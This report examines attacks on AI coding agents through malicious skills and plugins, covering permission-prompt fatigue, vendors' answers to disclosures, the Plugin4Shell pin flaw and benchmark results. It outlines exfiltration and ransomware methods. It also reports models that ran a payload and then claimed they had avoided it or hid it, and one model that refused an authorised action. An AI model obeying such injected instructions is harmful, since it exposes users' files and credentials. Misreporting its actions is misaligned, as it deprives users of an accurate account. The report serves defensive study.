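If a share *p* of all prompts is dangerous, and users approve a share *s* of the safe prompts and a share *d* of the dangerous ones, the overall approval rate is (1 − *p*)*s* + *pd*. Security depends on *d*, but if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a change in *d* from 0 to 100 percent raises the overall rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Out of 1,000 prompts, a user who refused the dangerous one and 29 harmless ones would have the same 97 percent approval rate as a user who approved the dangerous one and refused 30 harmless ones.

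Anthropic supports its interpretation by noting that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of permission prompts. This shows that the same people are willing to say no. However, a plan contains many decisions a user might want to change, and most plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. A single command to list some files gives users much less to object to, so some of the gap would exist even if they read everything.

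The approval rate shows that users seldom stop the agent when prompted. An attacker can therefore expect users to approve a command that looks like routine work in most cases, whether they are inattentive or have read it and found nothing wrong.

Anthropic measured *d* directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused, which puts *d* at about 86 percent.

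This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97 percent figure, though it comes from a post in which Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with auto mode. The setting could have biased the result either way. The testers had no files of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish quickly, but knowing that someone was evaluating them, even if they didn't know for what, may have made them more careful than usual.

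Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. That fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click through prompts from the start.

The share of users who refuse could well be lower than 13.6 percent for a malicious skill. Anthropic's testers saw an obviously dangerous command, while the altered PowerPoint skill would at most have produced a request to run a backup script, which looks like routine work.

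## How did the vendors answer the reports?

Anthropic told Cherny that users are responsible for running only skills they trust, yet testers the company hired approved about 86 percent of dangerous commands. In other cases, vendors patched some flaws within weeks and acknowledged others but left them open.

| Answer | Report | What the vendor did |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The behavior is intended | Cherny's ransomware skill | Anthropic said users must run only trusted skills |
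| The behavior is intended | Mitiga's capture of login tokens | Anthropic ruled it out of scope because the user had consented |
| The risk is real but remains | Rehberger's file upload, in Claude chat | Anthropic accepted the report in October 2025, but the route still worked in summer 2026 |
| The risk is real but remains | AIR's Plugin4Shell, in Gemini CLI | Google declined to patch a product it was retiring |
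| The product changed | The same file upload, in Cowork | Anthropic blocked other customers' keys and later explained the change |
| The product changed | Rehberger's invisible text | Claude Code was refusing it about a week later, perhaps not by design |
| A defect, patched | PromptArmor's sandbox bypass in Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Microsoft mitigated it within eight weeks |
| A defect, patched | Check Point's leak from ChatGPT | OpenAI closed the channel in February 2026 |
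| A defect, patched | AIR's Plugin4Shell, in Claude Code and Codex | Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes |

Some attacks, such as Mint Security's two skills, never get an answer because nobody asks for one.

Companies can also respond differently to the same flaw. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz reported to six vendors. Symbolic links (files that point to another place on the disk) in a malicious repository could lead an agent to write outside the project. According to ITPro, Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it.

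Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* reports similarly mixed vendor responses to a group of prompt injection flaws. One vendor engaged thoroughly, one paid a bounty but postponed the fix, and the rest closed the reports with little technical discussion. Cymulate considered GitHub the only vendor that had properly assessed its report. GitHub was slower than its rivals on Plugin4Shell, so a vendor's response to one report does not reliably predict its response to another. Neither GhostApproval nor the flaws Cymulate reported depended on a skill.

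### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked version

A plugin marketplace is a catalog that tells agents where to download each plugin. A marketplace can review one version of a plugin and record its commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of exactly that version. An agent that respects this "pin" should install the reviewed version and nothing else. In May 2026, AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check that they had done so. In outline, the attack worked like this:

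1. The attacker gained control of a plugin's repository, for example by stealing the maintainer's account.
2. They added a malicious version and gave it a label that looked the same as the reviewed version's hash.
3. The agent asked Git for the hash. Git returned the version with the matching label.
4. The agent installed that version and reported that it had installed the reviewed one.

Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. Someone who had installed the harmless version could therefore receive the malicious one without doing anything. The Next Web explains that the fix only required the agent to compare what it had downloaded with the pin and stop if they differed.

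AIR told all four vendors in June and published its findings on 17 September. The vendors responded as follows:

| Agent | Response | What outsiders could see |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
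| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch it | Google had moved consumer users to another tool, Antigravity CLI, in June |

The last column draws on *A Pinned Coding-Agent Plugin Is Not Always Pinned*, from the technology site Digital Matters. On 27 September, the site compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages. It found no security advisory from any of the four vendors, and no CVE (an entry in the public catalog of known security flaws).

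Anthropic's notes for the fixed release, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179*, list nine changes, including a repair to mouse-wheel scrolling and a limit on promotional banners, but don't mention the pin. Anthropic had a good reason to leave it out in June, because a note could have pointed attackers to the same flaw in three other products. That reason largely disappeared when AIR published. A company that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly.

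Many of the millions of agents that AIR described as affected in its headline may have been hard to attack. AIR acknowledges that a marketplace could block the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, because GitHub rejects labels that look like a hash. Users of those three agents were therefore at risk mainly from plugins hosted elsewhere. Gemini CLI users didn't have that protection.

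The attacker also had to control a plugin's repository. In earlier research, the company AIR said that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills had affected 134,000 agents.

### Why a broken promise is easier to call a defect

AIR showed that the owner of a plugin's repository could change what a pinned install delivers, even though GitHub's reference for Copilot's command-line plugins describes pinned installs as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves." Anyone can test GitHub's claim by comparing the installed files with the reviewed version, without deciding whether either is malicious. Fixing the problem also places no burden on honest plugin authors.

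Cherny's ransomware skill offers no such test, because it ran code, which Anthropic said skills could do. To prevent the attack, engineers would have to restrict what scripts can access, find a reliable way to recognize malicious ones, or remove scripts, which many legitimate skills need. Each option would change the product for everyone, so a vendor can reasonably treat the choice as a design decision.

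This distinction explains several other answers. Microsoft's sandbox was supposed to block outside connections, so a bypass was plainly a defect. In Rehberger's test, the sandbox enforced its allowlist correctly, and Anthropic at first dismissed the report.

This rule has exceptions. Anthropic changed its mind about Rehberger's report within a week, and PromptArmor presented the Teams theft as a design risk even though Copilot Cowork's behavior contradicted Microsoft's documentation.

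A vendor can also keep its list of defects short by promising little. In its prompt, Anthropic warns that Claude may use a skill's code and does not claim that anyone has checked it. If Anthropic had told Cherny in the prompt that Claude had reviewed the whole skill, her attack would have exposed a defect, although the danger to the user would have been the same. A vendor that answers "working as intended" is therefore addressing whether the product matches its description, while users mostly want to know whether it is safe.

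### What the documentation asks of users

Anthropic gives its most specific warnings in its guide for administrators. In an eight-step checklist, it tells them to read every file in a skill, run its scripts in a sandbox and list the commands in its instructions to Claude. It also tells them to pay particular attention to skills that both read files and use the network, and to confirm that every link leads to the expected domain. Checking the links could have exposed the false documentation link in AIR's landing-page skill.

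In the guide, Anthropic also advises companies to pin skills to particular versions, fully review every later update and keep authors from reviewing their own work. It recommends computing a checksum, another kind of fingerprint, for each reviewed skill and checking it at deployment. This resembles the hash-based approval that Li and colleagues proposed, except that the company has to set it up itself.

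Anthropic's default settings are less strict than its advice. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, users can upload their own skills by default, and on Team plans they can normally also share them with colleagues. The default setting for publishing to the whole organization on Team plans is usually "Open", so a member's skill goes into the shared library without review.

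Enterprise plans generally require an owner's approval by default, unless automatic scanning is on. Even where the company requires review, owners can publish their own skills without anyone else's approval. A small company that keeps the default settings gets almost none of the review that Anthropic's guide recommends.

Skills that an owner provides to the organization also load in Claude Code on the computers of developers who sign in with their Claude account, unless an administrator turns this off.

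GitHub's plugin reference covers how the product behaves much more than how to recognize a malicious plugin. Some of that behavior protects users. For example, a repository can't turn on automatic updates for a marketplace, so a developer who copies a stranger's project doesn't also start receiving new plugin versions. The main precaution the reference offers against later changes is pinning, which NewReleases' *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* lists as a new feature.

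Pinning keeps a reviewed version in place but does not help decide whether that version was safe. Anthropic's checklist is far more useful for that decision. GitHub's wording is easier to hold the company to, because it states what the software will do.

Advice for one agent may not apply to another, even for the same plugin, because the shared format leaves permissions and sandboxing to each vendor. OpenAI has been strengthening its own controls. Its August 2026 release notes, copied by NewReleases, list stronger isolation for plugins and a change that denies network access when a policy update fails.

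### Who is responsible for a malicious skill?

Vendors argue that skills are software and are meant to run code. They are right that no company can guarantee that every program its customers install isn't malicious. A vendor that inspected the code of AIR's landing-page skill would have found nothing to block. But most users had even less chance of noticing the problem, which weakens the reply that users should choose more carefully.

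Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes two reports, neither about a skill, that Anthropic closed as "Informative." Anthropic compared the behavior to Git's credential helper, a feature that runs another program to supply login details. Phoenix Security accepts the comparison but points out that Git's helper has had seven CVEs of the same kind since 2020, and that Git's developers added protections after each. Skills may well carry the same risks as older software, but users can then fairly expect vendors to add protections as attackers find those risks.

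Vendors also say they warn users and ask permission. In *It's not a bug, it's spec*, Kwon describes a prompt injection that rewrites a coding agent's list of MCP servers. Kwon reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVEs because the change "requires explicit user permission." Kwon objects that this permission usually amounts to having installed the program.

Red Hat (2026) makes a similar point about Claude Code plugins. A skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which connects to an MCP server, though the user agreed only to install the plugin. A permission prompt in Manual mode may interrupt that chain, but it won't show every later step. The user has therefore consented, but too narrowly to cover whatever the last script does.

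Anthropic built both Cowork's virtual machine and auto mode so that safety would depend less on users' judgment. Those sensible decisions are better evidence against relying on consent than anything its critics have published. They are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reply to Mitiga, in which it treated the user's initial consent as settling the matter. Mitiga did accept that this ruling was defensible.

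Critics say approval prompts suggest more review than took place. *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain* argues that vendors put a confirmation dialog where they needed a security boundary. That describes the design well, but it is less certain what users believe. Cherny didn't ask any users what they took the prompt to mean, and Anthropic's experiment recorded whether people approved but not why. Some may have thought Claude had checked the command, while others were probably tired of prompts. Clearer wording would help the first group much more than the second.

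The other main objection is that companies sell assistant agents to people who can't inspect code. It is strongest for Claude Cowork and Microsoft Copilot Cowork, since an accountant, for example, can't follow a checklist that begins with reading every script. It is weaker for Claude Code and Cursor, because most of their users can read a short program. But a developer could also miss a few well-disguised lines, like those in PromptArmor's skill for Copilot Cowork.

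Sometimes the person running a skill didn't choose it. GitHub (2026) lets companies have plugins install automatically when employees sign in to Copilot's command-line agent, and Anthropic lets owners mark a published item as "Required." Any blame for the choice then falls on the administrator who made it, who is also the person most likely to have the time and training to follow Anthropic's checklist.

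It seems fairest to hold each side responsible for what it controls. Users and their employers choose where skills come from, while vendors decide how much one approval covers, whether it survives an update and which protections are on by default. By that standard, Anthropic could fairly say that Cherny's hypothetical victim chose a bad skill, but Anthropic had also decided that approving a GIF maker would let it download and start any program. The vendors' responsibility is much clearer in Plugin4Shell, because the users and marketplaces who relied on pins had followed the recommended procedure and the agents failed to carry it out.

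### How much can outsiders check?

Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products or services, including Cato Networks, Datadog, Mitiga and AIR. SentinelOne, which published *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, sells endpoint protection. Rehberger works independently, and Schmotz and colleagues published their PowerPoint attack as a research paper.

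A commercial interest gives a company reason to choose alarming examples and describe them in broad terms, though it doesn't make a demonstration false. AIR says in its Plugin4Shell post that customers of its marketplace and filter were not affected. It also calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, although the post describes AIR's earlier work on hijacked skill repositories.

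The technical findings are mostly easy to check. Anyone with Git can test how it handles a label that looks like a hash, and OpenAI's change to Codex is public. Datadog's main result follows from Anthropic's description of dynamic context, and a developer can reproduce the order of events with a harmless command. Anthropic confirmed the Cowork file theft in its account of the incident. The exact Claude Code version that fixed Plugin4Shell is less certain, because it comes from AIR's account of what Anthropic told it.

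The numbers are much harder for outsiders to check. They would need AIR's server logs to confirm how many agents its skill reached. Vendors' figures are also hard to check. For example, only Anthropic has the usage data behind its approval rate.

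## Do model refusals and the newer controls stop malicious skills?

Most of the demonstrations ran only a few times, so they can't show how often an agent refuses a malicious skill. Two research groups measured this in 2026 by giving agents hundreds or thousands of such skills.

### Skill-Inject

In February 2026, Schmotz and colleagues published Skill-Inject, a benchmark of 23 skills for tasks such as document editing, machine learning and payment handling. They added a malicious instruction to an otherwise useful skill and gave the agent an ordinary task that required the skill. They scored the user's task and the attacker's separately, since an agent can complete both.

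The benchmark pairs instructions with tasks in 202 combinations. In 76 of them the instruction is clearly harmful, such as one to delete the user's files, encrypt them for ransom or send phishing emails to every contact. The other 126 use "contextual" instructions (for example, to back up every document to a central server), which could be legitimate in one company and theft in another. The researchers tested the contextual instructions with no company policy, with a policy that authorized the action and with one that forbade it.

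The tests ran in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each inside an isolated container. Another model checked the command log and the changed files for evidence that the attack had run. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for eight of the models.

| Model | Clear harm, one run | Clear harm, at least one of five placements | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, policy forbids it |
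| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 19.4 | 26.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 38.9 | 30.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 63.9 | 46.0 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 32.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 75.0 | 57.6 | 45.3 |

The contextual figures need some caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. Without a policy, they range from 41 to 79 percent in the main text but from 8.6 to 67.6 percent in the appendix's detailed results, which this section uses. Haiku 4.5 is lowest and Gemini 3 Flash is highest in both, so those two rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

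Sonnet 4.5 carried out clearly harmful instructions more often than ambiguous ones. The researchers classified instructions by the damage they do, so even one classed as clearly harmful can look innocent. In one example, the skill asks for a file-integrity check, but the script that supposedly performs it deletes the user's files. Both kinds of attack worked better with scripts than with plain text. Contextual attacks succeeded 71.8 percent of the time with a script and 53.8 percent without, often because the model ran the script without opening it.

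Haiku 4.5 has the best scores in the table, but it completed only 65 percent of the users' tasks in the contextual tests without a policy, compared with 96 percent for Opus 4.5. Some attacks may have failed because Haiku didn't get far enough in the task to reach them.

A policy that forbade the action helped most models. It cut the rate for GPT-5.2 from 30.2 to 6.5 percent but did little for Gemini 3 Pro. These policies addressed the specific kind of action in the attack, such as file transfers to unapproved destinations. A company would have to anticipate that kind of action to write the right rule, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

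An attacker who could also add a sentence to the skill's description undid much of the policy's protection. In tests on three models, the attack success rate under a forbidding policy rose from 26.1 to 43.7 percent. This supports Li and colleagues' point that reviewers shouldn't skim the header.

Refusals can also block legitimate actions. When the policy authorized the action, Opus 4.5 carried it out in only 1.4 percent of cases, because it tended to treat the policy as part of the attack. A company would have found it very hard to get Opus 4.5 to use a real backup server.

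### Thousands of skills against Gemini CLI and Qwen Code

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers had begun using coding agents, on *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They took 471 Linux commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attackers. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 malicious skills. Each skill presented its command as a setup step that the agent had to run before starting work.

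The researchers put each skill in a project and asked the agent to build a simple web app. They tested Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source agent, with Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both ran with every action auto-approved and a two-minute limit.

The attack succeeded in 95.5 to 96.1 percent of completed runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0 percent with Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range counts the runs that a majority of three small language models judged successful after reading the transcripts. The higher figure adds runs in which the agent plainly committed to the command but two of the three judges missed it. Which model wrote the description made little difference.

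"Success" here is a much weaker standard than in Skill-Inject, because an agent only had to state that it would run the command. Yang and colleagues looked separately for evidence that the command had been executed and found it in one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the two-minute limit and a restrictive test environment, which often stopped the agent after it had announced its plan. That is plausible, but it is still unclear how many of the announced commands would have worked.

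The Qwen Code result also depends on how one reads ambiguous transcripts. Qwen's responses often mentioned the setup step and then moved on to the web app without clearly agreeing to run the step. One judge put Qwen's rate at 22.4 percent and another at 94.8 percent. One of the researchers labeled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the judges' votes, which gave an estimate of 70.9 percent, plus or minus about five points. The Gemini figure is firmer because Gemini's responses usually included an explicit agreement to run the command.

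Only 1.99 percent of runs contained an explicit refusal on safety grounds. In most other failed attacks, the agent either never mentioned the malicious step or mentioned it and carried on with the app. The agent avoided harm by accident in these runs, and a slightly different task could change the outcome. Qwen Code also declined some commands because they were unrelated to building a web app. Refusing unrelated commands doesn't require the agent to recognize an attack, so it could help against well-disguised ones.

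Qwen Code complied with 38.5 percent of the commands that sent stolen data out, while Gemini CLI complied with 95.5 percent. Qwen Code's rate was 84.7 percent for commands meant to avoid detection. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen identified network transfers as outside its assigned task.

They call their rates a lower bound, since a real attacker could write a subtler skill. But the setup favored the attacker, because the request told the agent to look for available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking, and nobody was there to refuse them. The results don't cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and Google has been retiring Gemini CLI.

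### From an attack rate to a user's risk

Neither study measured the chance that a given user comes to harm. For that to happen, the user must install a malicious skill, the agent must load it, the agent must comply, and nothing else may stop the damage:

P(harm) = P(install) × P(load, once installed) × P(comply, once loaded) × P(damage, once the agent complies)

The benchmarks estimate only the third term, how often the agent complies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 installs a malicious skill, half of them use it, the agent complies 40 percent of the time, and half of those attempts do damage. A user's risk of harm is then one in 10,000. If the agent complies 96 percent of the time, the risk is 2.4 in 10,000. For someone who has already installed the skill, the chance of harm is 10 percent with the first agent and 24 percent with the second, which is why the source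 of a skill matters so much.

The third term also depends on more than the agent. In Skill-Inject, attacks in the Word and PowerPoint skills succeeded up to about 45 percent of the time, while those in several other skills never did. Part of this difference comes from which attacks the researchers paired with each skill.

One also cannot treat repeated attempts as independent. If they were, Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate of 46.3 percent would give an attacker about a 95 percent chance of at least one success in five tries, and Opus 4.5's 15.9 percent would give about 58 percent. The observed figures were 66.7 and 19.4 percent. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different sets of attacks, but the likely explanation is that some instructions usually work on a given model and others almost never do.

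This helps a user who meets a random malicious skill several times, but it hurts anyone who meets one that its author has tested, because an attacker can buy the same agent, try several versions privately and publish only the one that works. Schmotz and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker who tailored an instruction to one task and model might do much better than the attacks in their benchmark.

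### Why vendors' own figures are lower

Vendors publish far lower rates for prompt injection in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, quotes a rate of 0.41 percent for attacks on coding from the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8. Each scenario had 200 attempts, and the attacks adapted to the model's responses. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and it extends Mythos 5's results to Fable 5.

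OpenAI's failure rates are also low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives averages of 2.94 to 3.77 percent for three GPT-5.6 models when the malicious text was in material the agent processed. For direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05 percent of the time. TechRepublic notes that these percentages are not the probability of a real breach.

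Newer models explain some of the gap with Skill-Inject, but the tests also measure different abilities. In a typical prompt injection test, a model can do well by learning not to follow instructions in emails, web pages or tool output. With a skill, the model has to follow most of the skill author's instructions and pick out the bad one.

System cards also report how often a model refuses malicious requests from users. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused such requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused legitimate requests more often. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports refusal rates for malicious coding similar to those of other recent Claude models. These rates have little bearing on whether a malicious skill succeeds, because its victim asks for something harmless, such as a GIF.

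An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the setting, even against the same model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent without the extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

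None of these rates is for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to a review by the commentator Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, states that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to tests with malicious skills.

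### Anthropic's skill and plugin scanning

A skill scanner tries to catch malicious skills before an agent uses them. Skill-Inject tested a simple version, in which a language model read each skill and said whether it would recommend it. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1 percent of the clean skills and 4.4 percent of the malicious ones, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 35.3 percent of the malicious ones. Models seem to find it easier to judge a skill when that is their only task than to notice one malicious line while doing another job.

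Anthropic now offers a scanner of this general kind. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) dates its introduction to August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, Claude reviews a third-party skill or plugin when someone uploads or edits it, usually within two minutes, and gives one of three results:

| Result | Meaning | What happens |
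| :- | :- | :- |
| Pass | The scan found nothing concerning | The skill installs normally |
| Warn | Claude couldn't fully verify the skill | Users must acknowledge a caution banner before using it |
| Fail | The scan detected malicious content | Claude blocks the skill and explains why |

Claude also blocks a skill until its scan has finished. Owners, and members with permission to manage the organization's skills, can allow a blocked skill. Their approval applies only to that version, and Claude scans the next one. Allowing a skill also removes the warning for everyone with access to it, so colleagues won't learn from the banner that the scan had flagged it.

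Scanning is available only on Enterprise plans, where it is on by default for organizations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. Novaknown points out that Enterprise has a minimum of 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. Anthropic sells its Team plan to groups as small as two and opened its plugin marketplace to them in February. Small companies are less likely to employ someone who can review code, so they would probably benefit most from scanning.

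Even on an Enterprise plan, scanning leaves out:

- skills and plugins that were in the organization before someone turned scanning on
- skills that users create with Claude
- skills shared through a connected MCP server, and MCP servers themselves
- skills that developers upload through Anthropic's API
- all skills in organizations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data or use its configuration for US health-privacy law

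Because of the first exclusion, an organization that turns on scanning after an incident won't find out whether it already has a malicious skill unless users re-upload or edit the old skills. The last exclusion leaves out some of the organizations with the most sensitive data.

Anthropic warns that when an API request doesn't specify a skill's version, Claude uses the latest one. Anyone in the workspace who uploads a new version can therefore change what a company's live agents run, and no scan checks the new version first. Anthropic tells API customers to rely on manual review and fixed versions instead.

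Project skills in Claude Code don't appear to go through the scanner either, because copying a repository doesn't upload anything to Claude. The scanner probably wouldn't have checked the PowerPoint skill or Datadog's altered Clawsights, let alone Mitiga's skill for Cursor.

Turning on the scanner can also remove a human check, because Enterprise plans then stop requiring an owner's approval by default. This makes sense only if the scanner catches malicious skills at least as well as the owner does. The scanner may do better than an owner who approves skills without reviewing them, but it probably does worse than one who follows Anthropic's checklist.

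### The skill that passed the scan

PromptArmor tested the scanner with a backdoored skill presented as a tool for preparing financial market briefings, and the scanner graded it "pass". PromptArmor's post is undated, but if Novaknown's date for the scanner is right, the post is from August 2026 at the earliest.

Anthropic tells customers that passing the scan doesn't guarantee a skill is safe in every respect. That caveat doesn't quite cover this case, because Anthropic gives quietly sending data somewhere it shouldn't go as an example of what the scanner looks for, and PromptArmor's skill did that. PromptArmor's post does not include a response from Anthropic.

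PromptArmor then ran the skill in Claude chats with four models. The user had uploaded a portfolio as a PDF, and the payload was meant to send it to the attacker's Claude account by the route that had worked in Cowork.

| Model | Did it run the payload? | What it told the user |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fable 5 | Yes | It recognized the attack, and the chat then switched to Opus 4.8 and explained what had happened |
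| Sonnet 5 | Yes | It claimed to have detected the attack and avoided running it |
| Haiku 4.5 | Yes | It delivered a normal report, although it had noticed the attack in its reasoning |
| Opus 5 | No | It found the payload while doing its own analysis of the data |

In the first three cases the user lost the file, but the consequences could differ. A Fable 5 user would know about the theft and could warn their clients or employer. A Sonnet 5 user would believe the file was safe, like the user in Datadog's test, where Claude refused a skill after it had already sent out a GitHub token. Haiku 4.5 may be the most troubling of the three, because it detected the problem but left it out of its answer.

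Fable 5's result also shows that prompt injection figures are of little use to someone installing a skill. The model had one of the lowest published attack success rates for coding, yet it ran the payload and identified what the code did only afterwards. The test doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because it covered a single skill in a different setting.

Opus 5 avoided the attack partly because it used the skill only to fetch the data, then analyzed the data itself instead of running the rest of the skill's code. PromptArmor believes the attack would probably have succeeded if the backdoor had been in the code that Opus 5 did run. The comparison between models is loose because PromptArmor ran the skill several times but gives no counts, and each model used its own default level of reasoning.

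The models that ran the payload noticed it afterwards only because the skill's code happened to put it at the top of the report. PromptArmor warns that such a payload can run without entering the model's context, so the model would have nothing to refuse or report.

The payload could not have sent the file out of an Enterprise organization with network access off, which Harmonic Security describes as the default for new organizations.

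Yang and colleagues propose a scanner that would compare what a skill claims to do with what its code does, but they haven't tested how well it would work. It should catch a GIF maker that starts unrelated programs. It would have more trouble with AIR's landing-page skill, which passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, according to The Next Web. That skill's description matched its files, and the attack came later from a web page.

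### Reviewing code, fixing versions and isolating the agent

Three older precautions don't depend on the model's judgment. Someone can read the whole skill before installing it, the agent can keep to the exact version that person read, and the user can run the agent where it can reach few files, credentials and network addresses. The table gives estimates of what each precaution would have done, based on how the attacks worked. The researchers didn't test most combinations of precaution and attack.

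| Demonstration | Reading it first | Fixing the version | Isolating the agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| PowerPoint skill | Yes, the upload script was in the folder | No | Yes, the network limit on claude.ai blocked the upload |
| GIF skill with ransomware | Yes, the added function was visible | No | Mostly, by blocking the download or confining the encryption |
| Word file in Claude Cowork | Only if the reader found the faint text | No | No, Cowork was already in a virtual machine |
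| Test-writing skill in Cursor | Probably, the checklist included the transfer | No | Only with a limit on which repositories it could reach |
| Slack skill in Claude Code | Probably | No | No, the messages went through a permitted connection |
| Datadog's altered Clawsights | Yes, the commands were in SKILL.md | No | Yes, if the GitHub token wasn't there to steal |
| Teams message in Copilot Cowork | Possibly, in five of 81 lines | No | No, the data left through Teams |
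| AIR's landing-page skill | Only by checking who owned the linked site | No, the web page changed and the skill didn't | Probably, by blocking the download |
| AIR's Plugin4Shell | No, the malicious version came after the review | Yes, in an agent that checks the version | It would have limited the damage |
| PromptArmor's market-briefing skill | Possibly, with a close reading of the code | No | Only with network access off |

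Reading the skill would have stopped more of these attacks than either of the other measures, but it is the hardest to do well. The PowerPoint skill in Skill-Inject is about 253,000 characters, which as ordinary prose would be more than 40,000 words and take nearly three hours to read. Few people will read that much before editing a presentation. Reviewing skills makes more sense for a company, where one person can check a skill for hundreds of colleagues.

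A reviewer should also run the skill in a sandbox, as Anthropic recommends, and compare what it does with its description. This might have exposed the PowerPoint upload or the GIF skill's download to someone who had missed them in the code, but it would not have caught AIR's skill during the weeks when its link led to Google's real documentation. Hoppe says the trick exploits the gap between review and use.

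Fixing a skill's version looks weak in the table because the researchers usually made the skill malicious before the user installed it, so a fixed version would have preserved the attack. It helps when a good skill later turns bad, as in the hijacked repositories and quiet updates to shared skills described earlier. But it is of little use without a review, since someone has to decide which version to keep.

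Isolation is the only one of the three that can still help when nobody has noticed that a skill is malicious. It works best when the agent has only the credentials it needs. A developer who tries a stranger's skill in a fresh virtual machine, with a copy of one project and no saved logins, can lose little beyond that project. The setting that disables dynamic-context commands is a more direct remedy for Datadog's attack.

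Yang and colleagues also recommend having a person approve commands that could do serious harm. Since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, this would help only if the requests were rare and clear enough for people to read. Schmotz and colleagues prefer to give each skill only the access it needs and to check any action that affects the outside world against the current task.

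Limiting access this way also stops some attacks that isolation can't. For instance, the read-only Slack connection that Mitiga recommends would have kept Claude from sending the phishing links.
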